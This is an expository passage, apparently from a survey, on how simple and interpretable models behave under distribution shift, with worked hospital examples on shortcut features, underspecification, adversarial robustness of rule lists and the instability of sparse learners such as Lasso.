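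To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the cases, which breaks its link to the outcome. When they shuffled all 49 slab features at once, the networks still ranked the cases perfectly, with a score of 1.0 on a measure related to AUROC. Shuffling only the linear feature reduced the score to 0.5, which is chance. The results were the same with 249 slab features. The networks were capable of learning the slabs, because networks trained without the linear feature on the same number of cases reached 100% accuracy.

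The networks showed this preference even when it made them less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict at most 95% of cases correctly, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, could predict all of them. The networks relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 94% to 95% on new cases.

Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Two common remedies, averaging several independently trained networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, still produced models that ignored every complex feature in these datasets.

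Shah and colleagues make clear that extending these results to real distribution shifts relies on a hypothesis that shortcuts in real data tend to be simple features. The portable X-ray flag is one such shortcut, but the artificial datasets cannot show how common they are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this evidence came from semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

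The problem can be worse for interpretable models. A network that ignores the slab features could still learn them with a different training method, but a model limited to one threshold per feature cannot represent them. If the linear feature stops being predictive, that model has no other feature to use.

More recent work has found that simplicity bias can also protect a model, depending on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. On average, the learner picks the model p with the smallest value of

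$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and N is the number of training cases. D(p) is the number of extra bits per case needed to record the outcomes because the model's predictions are imperfect. The learner pays the first cost once, but the second grows with the data. A more complex model therefore replaces a simpler one when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

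In an example with invented numbers, a shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.5 per case, and a stable rule takes 1,100 bits plus 0.1 per case. The learner switches to the stable rule at 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 cases. A more elaborate model that also memorizes the peculiarities of each training hospital takes 11,100 bits, with no additional bits per case, so it replaces the stable rule at 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 cases. The learner therefore uses the stable rule only between 2,500 and 100,000 cases. With fewer cases, a preference for simplicity leads it to the shortcut, and with more, the preference is too weak to keep it from using the hospital-specific details.

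Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the stable cue. In one experiment, its colour was a simple shortcut, and networks moved from colour to shape as data increased. In another, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the answer but required the network to memorize many patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks with more data. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

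The agreement is impressive, although the test conditions were favorable. The researchers acknowledge that the cues were artificial and easy to separate. They also estimated L(p) from how quickly similar networks learned each cue on its own, so they were using networks' behavior with one cue to predict their behavior with several.

Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a model more robust. This would be hard to do in practice, because finding the right amount of data requires knowing which cue is stable. The formula also implies that more data does not always stop a model from using a simple shortcut. At Hospital A, the X-ray rule is as short as the oxygen rule and makes fewer mistakes, so records from another million patients there would only increase its advantage. A fixed limit on the model's form has a similar effect, because no amount of data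 will make the learner choose a stable rule that is too long to be allowed.

The result also depends on how conspicuous the shortcut is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a training method that learns different features at a more even pace. The models again had to recognize digits, this time with a single misleading pixel in each image. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. For images more generally, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments by Teney and colleagues in which a built-in preference for simple functions improved performance. A preference for simplicity therefore does not reliably lead a model towards shortcuts or away from them.

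*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes two of the repairs researchers have proposed. One is to train a collection of models and keep the one that uses a pattern the others missed. The other is Group DRO, which trains a model to reduce its error in whichever group of cases it handles worst. Group DRO can correct for a shortcut only if the training data include a labelled group in which the shortcut fails.

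### Straight lines outside their range

A simple model can fail even if it uses the right input and the relationship never changes. Suppose y = x² in every environment, and the training data have x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{12}} = 1.$$

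The line passes through the average point, where x is 1/2 and y is 1/3, so its equation is y = x − 1/6. It fits well, accounting for about 94% of the variance in y.

If x is instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3. (Between any endpoints a and b, the slope is a + b.) The line fitted to the first range predicts about 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, is 0.07 on the first range and 1.16 on the new one.

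This is a pure covariate shift, so Proposition 1 does not cover it. As Lin and colleagues note, the slope of the best line depends on which parts of the range carry the most weight. The line can fail even when the new cases lie within the original range. A line fitted to x values spread evenly between 0 and 2 is right on average there, but its predictions average 0.25 too low in an environment where x runs only from 1.5 to 2.

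A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem, because outside the range of the training data, the shape a model assumes matters more than how closely it can fit that data. A quadratic fitted between 0 and 1 would be exactly right at x = 2. A decision tree fitted to the same data could predict at most 1 there, because a standard tree predicts averages of the outcomes in its training data. The tree can follow the curve more closely than the line within the training range, but it is further from the truth at x = 2.

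### Discarding a pattern that would have lasted

Within a single environment, a restriction can never improve the best model available. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a limit on which models a learner may choose. If the interpretable models are a subset H_I of a larger class H, then

$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \le \min_{h \in H_I} R(h),$$

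where R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. The larger class contains everything in the smaller one, so its best member is at least as good. A restriction can still help in practice by reducing estimation error.

Their analysis assumes that training and new cases come from the same distribution. A new environment can reverse the inequality, as it did when the bend in length of stay faded at Hospital B. But if an outcome follows sin(x) in every environment, as in an example from Lin and colleagues, a model that leaves out the curve will underfit.

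Omitting a stable curve adds the same amount of error wherever the inputs have the same distribution, but omitting an input or an interaction can add more error in the new environment than it did in the old one. In another fictional example, 40% of patients with low oxygen saturation need intensive care if they don't have chronic lung disease, but only 10% do if they have it, because a low reading is normal for them. At Hospital A, one in ten patients with a low reading has chronic lung disease. A model that uses only the oxygen reading gives all patients with a low reading a risk of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%, which is correct on average. Hospital B has a lung clinic, and six in ten of its patients with a low reading have the disease. Their average risk is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%, but the model still predicts 37%.

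A model that used both inputs and their interaction would give the right risk for both groups at both hospitals, so the change would be only a covariate shift. For the one-input model it is a relationship shift, because the same oxygen reading now goes with a different risk. Simplifying the model has turned a manageable shift into a harmful one. Lin and colleagues describe the same mechanism for unrecorded factors, but here Hospital A did record the factor and the one-input restriction excluded it.

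Including lung disease as a separate input would not be enough, because a points score would have to give a low oxygen reading the same number of points for every patient. The best number would still depend on how many patients have the disease.

### Why a random test set misses these failures

The usual way to check a model is to train it on a random portion of the data and measure its error on the rest. If all the data come from Hospital A, the test patients have the same devices and the same mix of diseases as the training patients, and staff take their X-rays in the same way. The test therefore estimates the model's error at Hospital A. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise but no more informative about Hospital B.

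The one-device and five-device models would make the same prediction for every test patient. The X-ray rule would beat the oxygen rule, and the line fitted between 0 and 1 would again account for about 94% of the variance. The model that ignores lung disease would correctly predict that 37% of test patients with low readings need intensive care.

Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines it, and Lin and colleagues summarize it as the possibility that learning procedures that perform almost identically on the same training data will produce substantially different results after the environment changes. The data do not determine which of the tied models to use, so the choice requires another criterion. At Hospital A, preferring fewer inputs would mean choosing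 the one-device model over the average, although the average is safer if a single device fails. That preference may be reasonable on other grounds, but it provides no information about Hospital B.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Benchmarks that test models in a different environment can show how often such differences matter. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents the best-known one for tabular data, with 15 tasks that each have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including gradient boosting, neural networks and techniques designed for robustness.

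They found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on new cases from the training environment and accuracy in the new environment. They take this as a sign that improving the first is likely to improve the second. But the correlation pools all 15 tasks, and some tasks may be easier than others in both environments. That would produce a high correlation even if the ranking of models within each task changed completely between environments. Someone choosing a model for one hospital needs to know how models rank within a task.

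The drop in accuracy varied widely by task. A well-tuned boosting model lost 1.25 percentage points when it predicted people's incomes in a different region, and 34.49 points when it predicted students' answers at different schools. The drop was larger when the share of positive outcomes changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Together, that change and the accuracy before the shift accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate where 10% of outcomes are positive and 60% accurate where 40% are.

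The robustness methods, including Group DRO, tended to shrink the drop by lowering accuracy in the training environment, without raising it in the new one. Under Lukas's rule, that would count as an improvement. Gardner and colleagues didn't test linear models, rule lists or GAMs, so their results don't show whether simpler models fail sooner.

Newer comparisons add tabular foundation models. These are large networks that researchers train in advance on a huge number of tables. They take the labelled training cases as part of their input and predict new cases without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks and report that AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. (They also say that every model got worse on every task, but their own breakdown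 includes a few slight improvements.)

One of the three tasks was to predict whether borrowers would repay a home equity loan. The boosting model in TableShift lost 22.58 points of accuracy on that task, but none of the foundation models lost more than 0.060 in AUROC. The difference may come partly from the use of two measures, since a change in the share of positive cases can reduce accuracy without affecting how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

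Loza and colleagues conclude that models that perform better before a shift tend to perform better after it, but their loan results fit that conclusion poorly. The models' AUROCs all lay between 0.70 and 0.74 before the shift and spread out more afterwards. The two highest scores after the shift came from versions of a model called TabICL whose earlier results had been middling. Underspecification is a reason we would expect this when several models are nearly tied. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz similarly argue that the models that win benchmark competitions in medicine are not necessarily the best for clinical use.

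Large pre-trained models are not consistently more robust than older methods. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares the foundation model TabPFN v2 with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting method, on nine datasets. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and relationship shift, with a smaller lead under covariate shift. For changes over time, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) cites work by Cai and Ye in which boosted trees remained competitive when the researchers refined the training procedure. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports accuracy losses ranging from catastrophic to negligible for newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets.

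Few comparisons include a simple model. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) compares how well logistic regression, TabPFN and two kinds of boosted trees predict anaemia in children in 16 countries. With all the local data available, AUROC within a country ranged from 0.59 to 0.76, and the models usually differed by less than 0.05. When the researchers held out whole countries for testing, AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 and depended more on the country than on the model. Logistic regression did not do much better or worse than the other models overall, but TabPFN ranked children more accurately in countries with fewer than about 200 training cases.

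A simple model can also keep its ranking of patients while its predicted risks become wrong. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) examines this by comparing foundation models with FLIC, a form of logistic regression, on several medical datasets. In exploratory results from a stroke trial, the average gap between predicted and observed risk under a shift was between 0.20 and 0.22 for both FLIC and the foundation models. Recalibrating each model on 500 local cases, which adjusts its predicted risks to match local outcomes, reduced the gap to between 0.014 and 0.023. For this kind of error, recalibrating on a few hundred local records helped far more than switching to a different type of model would have.

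A model may perform worse at a new hospital because it has learned something unreliable or because the patients there are harder to predict. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates the two explanations by picking out patients at the new hospital who resemble those in the original data. Ordinary testing showed a drop in performance at four hospitals. At one of them, the drop was more pronounced among the matched patients, which suggests that the model was less reliable there than earlier tests had indicated.

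This evidence doesn't show that simple models generally fail sooner or hold up better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which studies GAMs that also include interactions between pairs of inputs, says the question of whether interpretable models generalize differently from black boxes under a shift "remains largely unanswered". The simple model in both the anaemia and stroke comparisons is a logistic regression, so they provide little evidence about rule lists or very sparse scores, which are the models most likely to depend on a single measurement.

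## How small changes to inputs or training data affect simple models

Short models can have poor adversarial robustness and poor algorithmic stability for much the same reason. Their predictions may depend heavily on a single entry in a patient's record, and the models themselves may depend heavily on a single patient in the training data.

### Defeating a rule list by changing one entry

Suppose 400 of a fictional hospital's 1,000 patients need intensive care, and the hospital uses this list:

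```
IF oxygen saturation is recorded as normal THEN predict ward
ELSE predict intensive care
```

The list is wrong about 60 of the 400 because their saturation is normal, but it is right about the other 340. Changing "low" to "normal" in those 340 records makes the list wrong about them too, which adds 34 percentage points of error.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a general version for rule lists with yes-or-no inputs. Call the first rule's prediction negative, and let I be the position of the first rule that predicts positive. Each rule's condition joins at most l tests with "and". An attacker may change up to l + I − 1 entries in each record, and the true outcomes stay the same. The attack then raises the error by at least

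$$\frac{n_+ - \bar{n}_+}{n}$$

where n is the number of cases, n₊ is the number of positive cases, and n̄₊ is the number of positive cases that the rules before I already catch and get wrong. (The main text prints n in place of n₊, but the proof in the appendix establishes this version.) If every condition is a single test, one changed entry is enough, however long the list.

The proof concerns the cases that get past the early rules. To make the list wrong about a positive case, the attacker changes up to l entries so that the case meets the first rule's condition. To make it wrong about a negative case, the attacker changes up to l entries so that the case meets rule I's condition, plus at most one more for each earlier rule that would otherwise catch it. The attacker can therefore make the list wrong about all of these cases. Each rule predicts the majority outcome among the cases it catches,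 so before the attack the list was right about at least as many of these cases as there were positives among them. The attack is certain to turn at least that many correct predictions into errors.

The actual damage can be much greater, because the formula ignores negative cases that the early rules get right. Suppose 560 of the 600 patients who don't need intensive care have normal oxygen saturation. The list starts with 60 missed patients and 40 false alarms, an error rate of 10%. An attacker who can change the oxygen entry in either direction can make the list wrong about every patient, raising the error rate to 100%, whereas the theorem only guarantees a rise to at least 44%.

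Hsu and colleagues infer that balanced datasets are unlikely to permit robust rule lists. But imbalance alone does not make a rule list robust. Only one patient in ten at Hospital A needed intensive care, but the portable X-ray rule predicts intensive care first, so the 900 ward patients are the "positive" cases in the theorem. The rule applies to 45 of them, and the guaranteed increase in error is 85.5 percentage points.

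The theorem makes no comparison with complicated models, and Hsu and colleagues themselves cite work in which wider neural networks tended to be more vulnerable. What matters for this kind of attack is how many entries have to change. If the hospital recorded five separate yes-or-no readings of low oxygen and took a majority vote, an attacker would have to change three of them whenever all five agreed. A vote among five readings is still easy to follow, but a penalty on the number of inputs would remove the protection, as it did with the five temperature devices. (The remedy Hsu and colleagues prefer is to keep other accurate models in reserve and switch after an attack.)

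### When a small tree can be robust

If an attack is measured by the number of entries it changes, patients at 75% and 89% saturation count the same, since one change can make either reading "normal". In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) instead let the attacker change every number in the record, but none by more than r. They ask when a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, can be accurate, robust and small under that limit.

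How well a model can withstand small changes to its inputs depends on how far apart the two classes are. A dataset is r-separated if any two cases with different outcomes differ by at least 2r on at least one input. An attacker who can only change each input by less than r cannot make cases with different outcomes look the same, so a model could in principle classify all of them correctly.

Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that when each of d inputs is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, some tree of depth at most 6d/r fits r-separated training data perfectly. A tree that deep can have exponentially many branches, and some data require that many. For example, when every input is −1 or 1 and the outcome depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the data are 1-separated, but any tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ needs at least γ2^d nodes. With 20 inputs, even 60% accuracy takes more than 100,000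 nodes. Separation therefore makes accuracy and robustness possible, but the tree may be too large to read.

A small model requires a stronger assumption, linear separation with a margin γ. There must be weights w, whose absolute values add up to 1, such that

$$y\,(w \cdot x) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every case},$$

where y is 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one. After reversing the sign of any input with a negative weight, w · x is simply a weighted average of the inputs. It is at least γ for positive cases and at most −γ for negative ones.

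It follows that some threshold on a single input must beat chance. If we pick an input at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and a threshold at random between −1 and 1, a positive case with value x_i on that input passes the threshold with probability (1 + x_i)/2. Averaged over the choice of input, this probability is (1 + w · x)/2, which is at least (1 + γ)/2. The same calculation works for negative cases. Since random thresholds are right at least that often on average, some particular threshold must be too.

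The argument still holds if some cases count for more than others, so a learner can find one useful threshold, give more weight to the cases that need attention, and find another. Moshkovitz and colleagues use this to show that a standard tree-growing algorithm produces an accurate tree whose size does not depend on the number of inputs.

Such a tree need not be robust, because the two branches below its first question can lead to unrelated subtrees. A small change in one input may send a patient into what is effectively a different model. The researchers therefore switched to risk scores, which ask the same questions about everyone and add up the answers. Their algorithm, BBM-RS, works as follows:

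1. Move every training case towards the other class, by subtracting τ from each input of a positive case and adding τ to each input of a negative one.
2. Find the condition of the form "input i is at least θ" that best predicts the outcomes under the current case weights, and add it to the score.
3. Reweight the cases using a method called boost-by-majority, and repeat step 2 until the score has up to T conditions.
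4. Predict positive when at least half of the conditions hold.

All the conditions have the same direction, so raising an input can never turn a positive prediction into a negative one. An attacker with limit τ does the most damage to a positive case by lowering every input by τ, and step 1 has already added that altered case to the training data. If the score classifies that case correctly, it also classifies every smaller alteration correctly. Setting τ to γ/2 uses half the margin for robustness and leaves the other half for learning.

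The number of conditions needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε)/γ², where γ is the margin. With a margin of 0.2 and an error of 5%, that expression is about 75, before multiplying by a constant that the bound doesn't specify. "Small" here means that the size doesn't grow with the number of inputs, not that a doctor could memorize the score.

Real data also fit the assumption poorly. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 13 datasets and removed the cases that a linear classifier got wrong. The median margin among the remaining cases was 0.001, for which the same expression is about three million. They removed 3% of the cases from a breast cancer dataset, 23% from a diabetes dataset and 35% from the COMPAS dataset. Some datasets contain people with nearly identical entries but different outcomes, and no robust model can classify both correctly. Moshkovitz and colleagues call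 the assumption approximately correct for these datasets, which is fair for breast cancer but hard to accept for COMPAS.

The scores that BBM-RS produced were far shorter than the bound. The next table compares them with ordinary trees and with trees from RobDT, an algorithm designed to resist altered inputs. It covers the seven datasets with at least one input that has more than two possible values. Size is the number of questions in the model. Robustness is the average distance from a correctly predicted case to the nearest possible case that gets a different prediction, with every input scaled from 0 to 1. Each cell lists the values for the ordinary tree, RobDT and BBM-RS, in that order.

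| Dataset | Size | Accuracy (%) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 30.0 / 30.7 / 4.5 | 91 / 90 / 90 | 0.12 / 0.18 / 0.50 |
| Breast cancer | 15.2 / 7.4 / 11.0 | 94 / 94 / 96 | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 / 27.9 / 2.1 | 74 / 73 / 65 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 20.3 / 13.6 / 9.5 | 76 / 79 / 82 | 0.23 / 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 11.3 / 8.6 / 6.8 | 89 / 92 / 86 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.28 |
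| Mammography | 27.4 / 12.4 / 1.9 | 79 / 79 / 77 | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Spam | 153.9 / 72.3 / 5.6 | 92 / 87 / 79 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.05 |

The heart disease result is the most encouraging, since the score is the smallest, most accurate and (narrowly) most robust of the three. The diabetes result calls for caution, because the larger class makes up 65% of that dataset and a model that always predicted it would be just as accurate as the score. Such a model would have no conditions, and no attacker could change its prediction. It is therefore easy to make a model both smaller and more robust if accuracy is allowed to fall.

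The same doubt applies to an experiment in which the researchers raised τ from 0 to 0.25 on the spam data. The number of conditions fell from 22.5 to 2.3 and the robustness measure rose from 0.006 to 0.33. They read this as further evidence that interpretability and robustness go together, but a model that increasingly ignored its inputs would show the same pattern.

On the six datasets with only yes-or-no inputs, both kinds of tree had a robustness of exactly 0.50, as did BBM-RS on five of them, because the algorithms put their thresholds halfway between 0 and 1. This also explains why the results of Moshkovitz and colleagues are consistent with the theorem about rule lists. The oxygen list above has a robustness of 0.50 by this measure because no change smaller than 0.5 to a yes-or-no input affects it, but switching one input from yes to no, or from no to yes, can change its prediction.

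### Why a sparse learner can be unstable

Sparsity causes a different problem when the training data change. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that a learning algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable. They use a strict definition called uniform stability. Let f_S be the model that an algorithm learns from n training cases S, and let S∖i be the same data without case i. The algorithm has uniform stability β_n if

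$$|L(f_S, z) - L(f_{S \setminus i}, z)| \le \beta_n$$

for every possible dataset S, every removed case i and every test case z, where L is the loss. The bound is useful only if β_n shrinks as n grows.

Lasso and ridge regression, two popular ways of fitting a linear model, behave very differently under this definition. Both minimize the average squared error plus a penalty. Lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to make many weights exactly zero. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero.

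Suppose a hospital uses two thermometers, A and B, to predict how many extra days a patient will stay. Both record degrees above 37, and their readings are identical for 1,000 patients. Each degree adds one day, and the average squared reading is 1. For one more patient, who stays no extra days, A reads 0.1 and B reads 0. Both methods use a penalty multiplier of 0.1.

Lasso puts all its weight, 0.95, on thermometer B. Its penalty is the same however it divides that total between the two thermometers, so a tiny discrepancy in one patient's readings determines which one gets the weight. If the training data also includes a patient with no extra days for whom A reads 0 and B malfunctions and reads 3, lasso moves almost all the weight to A. It then predicts nearly zero extra days for this patient, compared with 2.85 when the patient is left out of the training data.

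Ridge regression gives each thermometer a weight of about 0.48, because splitting a total evenly between two weights halves the sum of their squares. Its prediction for the new patient is 1.43 days without that patient in the training data and 1.36 days with them. If the hospital had ten times as many ordinary patients, ridge's prediction would change by only 0.007 days, but Lasso's would still change by 2.85.

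*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a proof for Lasso with the same structure. The proof duplicates every input and adds one case in which the copies differ. Removing that case can change Lasso's loss by as much as the largest error Lasso could make with half as many inputs, and adding more data does not reduce this. The later paper extends the result from Lasso to sparse algorithms generally.

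Uniform stability is a worst-case standard, so a sparse algorithm can fail to meet it and still be stable on a particular dataset. At Hospital A, for instance, the algorithm would still choose the X-ray rule if any ten patients were replaced.

A model can predict well even if its choice of inputs is unstable. For example, if two thermometers agree for nearly every patient, the model's predictions for most patients will hardly depend on which one it uses. *Robust Regression and Lasso* proves that Lasso's error approaches that of the best linear model as data accumulate, if the penalty shrinks slowly enough. The paper's main result is that Lasso's penalty is equivalent to preparing for certain disturbances in the inputs, so Lasso is robust to those disturbances even though its choice of inputs can be unstable.

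The choice of thermometer matters to someone reading the model, who may conclude that the omitted one is uninformative. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting the alternatives. If inputs 1 and 2 are interchangeable, and so are 3 and 4, the method should list all four models that take one input from each pair and identify which inputs can replace each other.

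### Which penalties bring stability

Hsu and colleagues appear to contradict this result. They say that sparser models are more stable, and that a single sparse model has algorithmic stability "via regularization". They cite a theorem by Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in which a stronger penalty gives better uniform stability. But that theorem applies to reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which are families of functions with a built-in measure of size, and its penalty is the square of that size. Ridge regression is the simplest example. The theorem doesn't cover limits on the number of rules or leaves, which are a different kind of restriction.

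More generally, Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009) show in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* that an algorithm is uniformly stable if its penalty is strongly convex on bounded domains. Roughly, this means that the average of two different models always has a lower penalty than the average of their two penalties, by an amount that grows with the distance between the models. For example, if one model puts a weight of 0.95 on thermometer A and another puts it on thermometer B, the ridge penalty is 0.90 for each model and 0.45 for their average. The Lasso penalty is 0.95 for all three, so it doesn't favor any particular division of the weight between the thermometers.

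| Restriction | Treatment of two identical inputs | Uniform stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights, or squared size in a kernel space | Equal weights | β_n shrinks in proportion to 1/n |
| Other penalties that are strongly convex on bounded domains | Equal weights, if the penalty treats both alike | Stable, by the result of Wibisono and colleagues |
| Sum of absolute weights (Lasso) | May drop either one | No useful bound |
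| Limit on the number of rules or leaves | May drop either one | Not covered by either positive result |

Adding a squared penalty to Lasso's makes the total penalty strongly convex, so the combined method is stable. However, it gives weight to both thermometers instead of dropping the duplicate.

When a model is limited in the rules it can use, one patient in the training data can change the predictions for others, even in a dataset of a million patients. If two rules make the same number of mistakes on all the other patients, the remaining patient determines which one the model uses. Switching from one rule to the other changes the prediction for every case on which they disagree.

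Hsu and colleagues prove that for a tree with l leaves and d yes-or-no inputs, the mutual information between the tree and its training data is at most on the order of l log d, because the number of short trees is limited. They use this bound to show that a short tree reveals little about the people in the data. But even a little information can make a large difference to predictions. A learner that chooses only between the X-ray rule and the oxygen rule reveals at most one bit about its training data, yet that bit determines whether the error at Hospital B is 90% or 8%.

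### Small changes and new environments

An attacker picks the most damaging change for each patient, whereas ordinary recording errors aren't chosen to do damage. If clerks at the hospital with the oxygen list enter the wrong value for a random 1% of patients, the list's error rises from 10% to 10.8%, compared with 100% under the attack.

A new environment can resemble an attack when it changes the same entry for almost everyone. Nobody at Hospital B intended harm, but using the portable machine for everybody had this effect on the X-ray rule. The theorem about rule lists can therefore show that a model depends too heavily on an entry, but not how likely that entry is to change.

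The guarantee for separated data also applies when a new device shifts the readings slightly. If a model is right about a case and every input within r of it, it stays right when the device changes the readings by less than r and the outcome is unaffected. This limit may be tight. If temperatures between 35 and 42 degrees are scaled from 0 to 1, the τ of 0.05 that Moshkovitz and colleagues used corresponds to 0.35 degrees, so the guarantee doesn't cover a thermometer that reads a full degree high. It also doesn't cover a change in which patients arrive or in how their readings relate to the outcome.

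A stable model can still fail in a new environment, as the X-ray rule showed, but instability can make the result at a new hospital depend on chance. If one patient in the training data determines whether Lasso keeps thermometer A or B, and Hospital B's copy of one of them is faulty, then whether the model fails there also depends on that patient. Ridge regression would halve the damage by using both readings.

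Hsu and colleagues also prove that, under covariate shift, a model whose error is within ε/2 of the best available in the original environment is within ε of the best in the new one if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε²/8. This condition is strict, because if ε is 4 percentage points, any group's share of patients can differ by at most one percentage point between the two populations. The result applies to complex models as well as simple ones. It only limits how far a model falls short of the best available one, which may itself be much worse than before if the new patients are harder to predict.

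## Building stable relationships and expert knowledge into a simple model

A limit on the number of inputs or rules can discard stable relationships and keep unstable ones, which is how Hospital A kept the X-ray flag and dropped the oxygen reading. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model should ignore relationships that are likely to change between environments and keep those that are likely to last. Telling them apart is difficult, but modellers can compare several environments, assume a limit on how far the inputs will shift, or ask someone who knows the subject.

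### Testing which relationships hold everywhere

If a model uses exactly the direct causes of an outcome, its errors should follow the same pattern in every environment, provided that the environment doesn't affect the outcome by some other route. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, turn this idea into a search for the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows for linear models:

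1. Choose a set of inputs and fit one model to the pooled data from all environments.
2. Compare the residuals (actual outcomes minus predicted ones) across environments. Reject the set if their average or spread differs by more than chance would explain.
3. Repeat for every possible set, including the set with no inputs.
4. Keep the inputs that belong to every surviving set.

When the outcome is yes or no, step 2 checks whether patients with the same values of the chosen inputs have the same risk everywhere. Suppose that at Hospital A, 60 of the 100 patients with low oxygen need intensive care, and so do 40 of the other 900. The oxygen rule therefore makes 80 mistakes there. Hospital B has the same kinds of patients but uses the portable X-ray machine for everybody. Hospital C also uses the portable machine for everybody, but its patients are sicker, and 300 in every 1,000 have low oxygen.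 At all three hospitals, patients with the same oxygen reading have the same risk.

The table shows the share of patients who need intensive care. The last row assumes that staff at Hospital A used the portable machine for 90% of the patients who needed intensive care and 5% of the rest, whatever their oxygen reading.

| Inputs in the set | Patients compared | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
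|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everybody | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| X-ray flag | Those with the flag | 67% | 10% | 21% |
| Oxygen | Those with low oxygen | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | Those with the flag and low oxygen | 96% | 60% | 60% |

The only set that survives is oxygen on its own, so the method keeps oxygen. Without Hospital C, the empty set would also have survived, because the overall share is 10% at both of the other hospitals. The method would then have kept nothing, since it keeps only inputs that belong to every surviving set. Hospital B is enough to show that the X-ray flag is unreliable, but the method cannot confirm that oxygen matters until the data include a hospital with a different mix of oxygen readings.

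This caution gives the method its guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a set, the true set of causes survives at least 95% of the time. When it does, the final list contains only true causes, because an input must belong to every surviving set to be listed. Other sets that survive by accident can only shorten the list.

The guarantee is about causes, though, and a modeller may want accurate predictions. A reliable symptom is not a cause of the disease, so the method will usually leave it out, even if it would predict the disease well at every hospital. The search also quickly becomes impractical, since 30 inputs have more than a billion possible subsets. Modellers can shorten the list of candidates first, but the guarantee then depends on that step keeping every cause.

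### Preparing for larger shifts of a familiar kind

Anchor regression is less drastic. Instead of accepting or rejecting whole sets of inputs, it charges extra for errors that differ between environments. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Regression*, use the word "anchor" for a recorded variable that shifts the others but is not affected by them, such as which hospital a patient attends. With hospitals as the anchor, the method chooses the linear model that makes this sum smallest:

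$$\text{average of } (r - \bar r_e)^2 \;+\; \gamma \times \text{average of } \bar r_e^{\,2}$$

Here r is a patient's residual and r̄_e is the average residual at that patient's hospital. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression, and a larger γ puts more weight on differences between hospitals.

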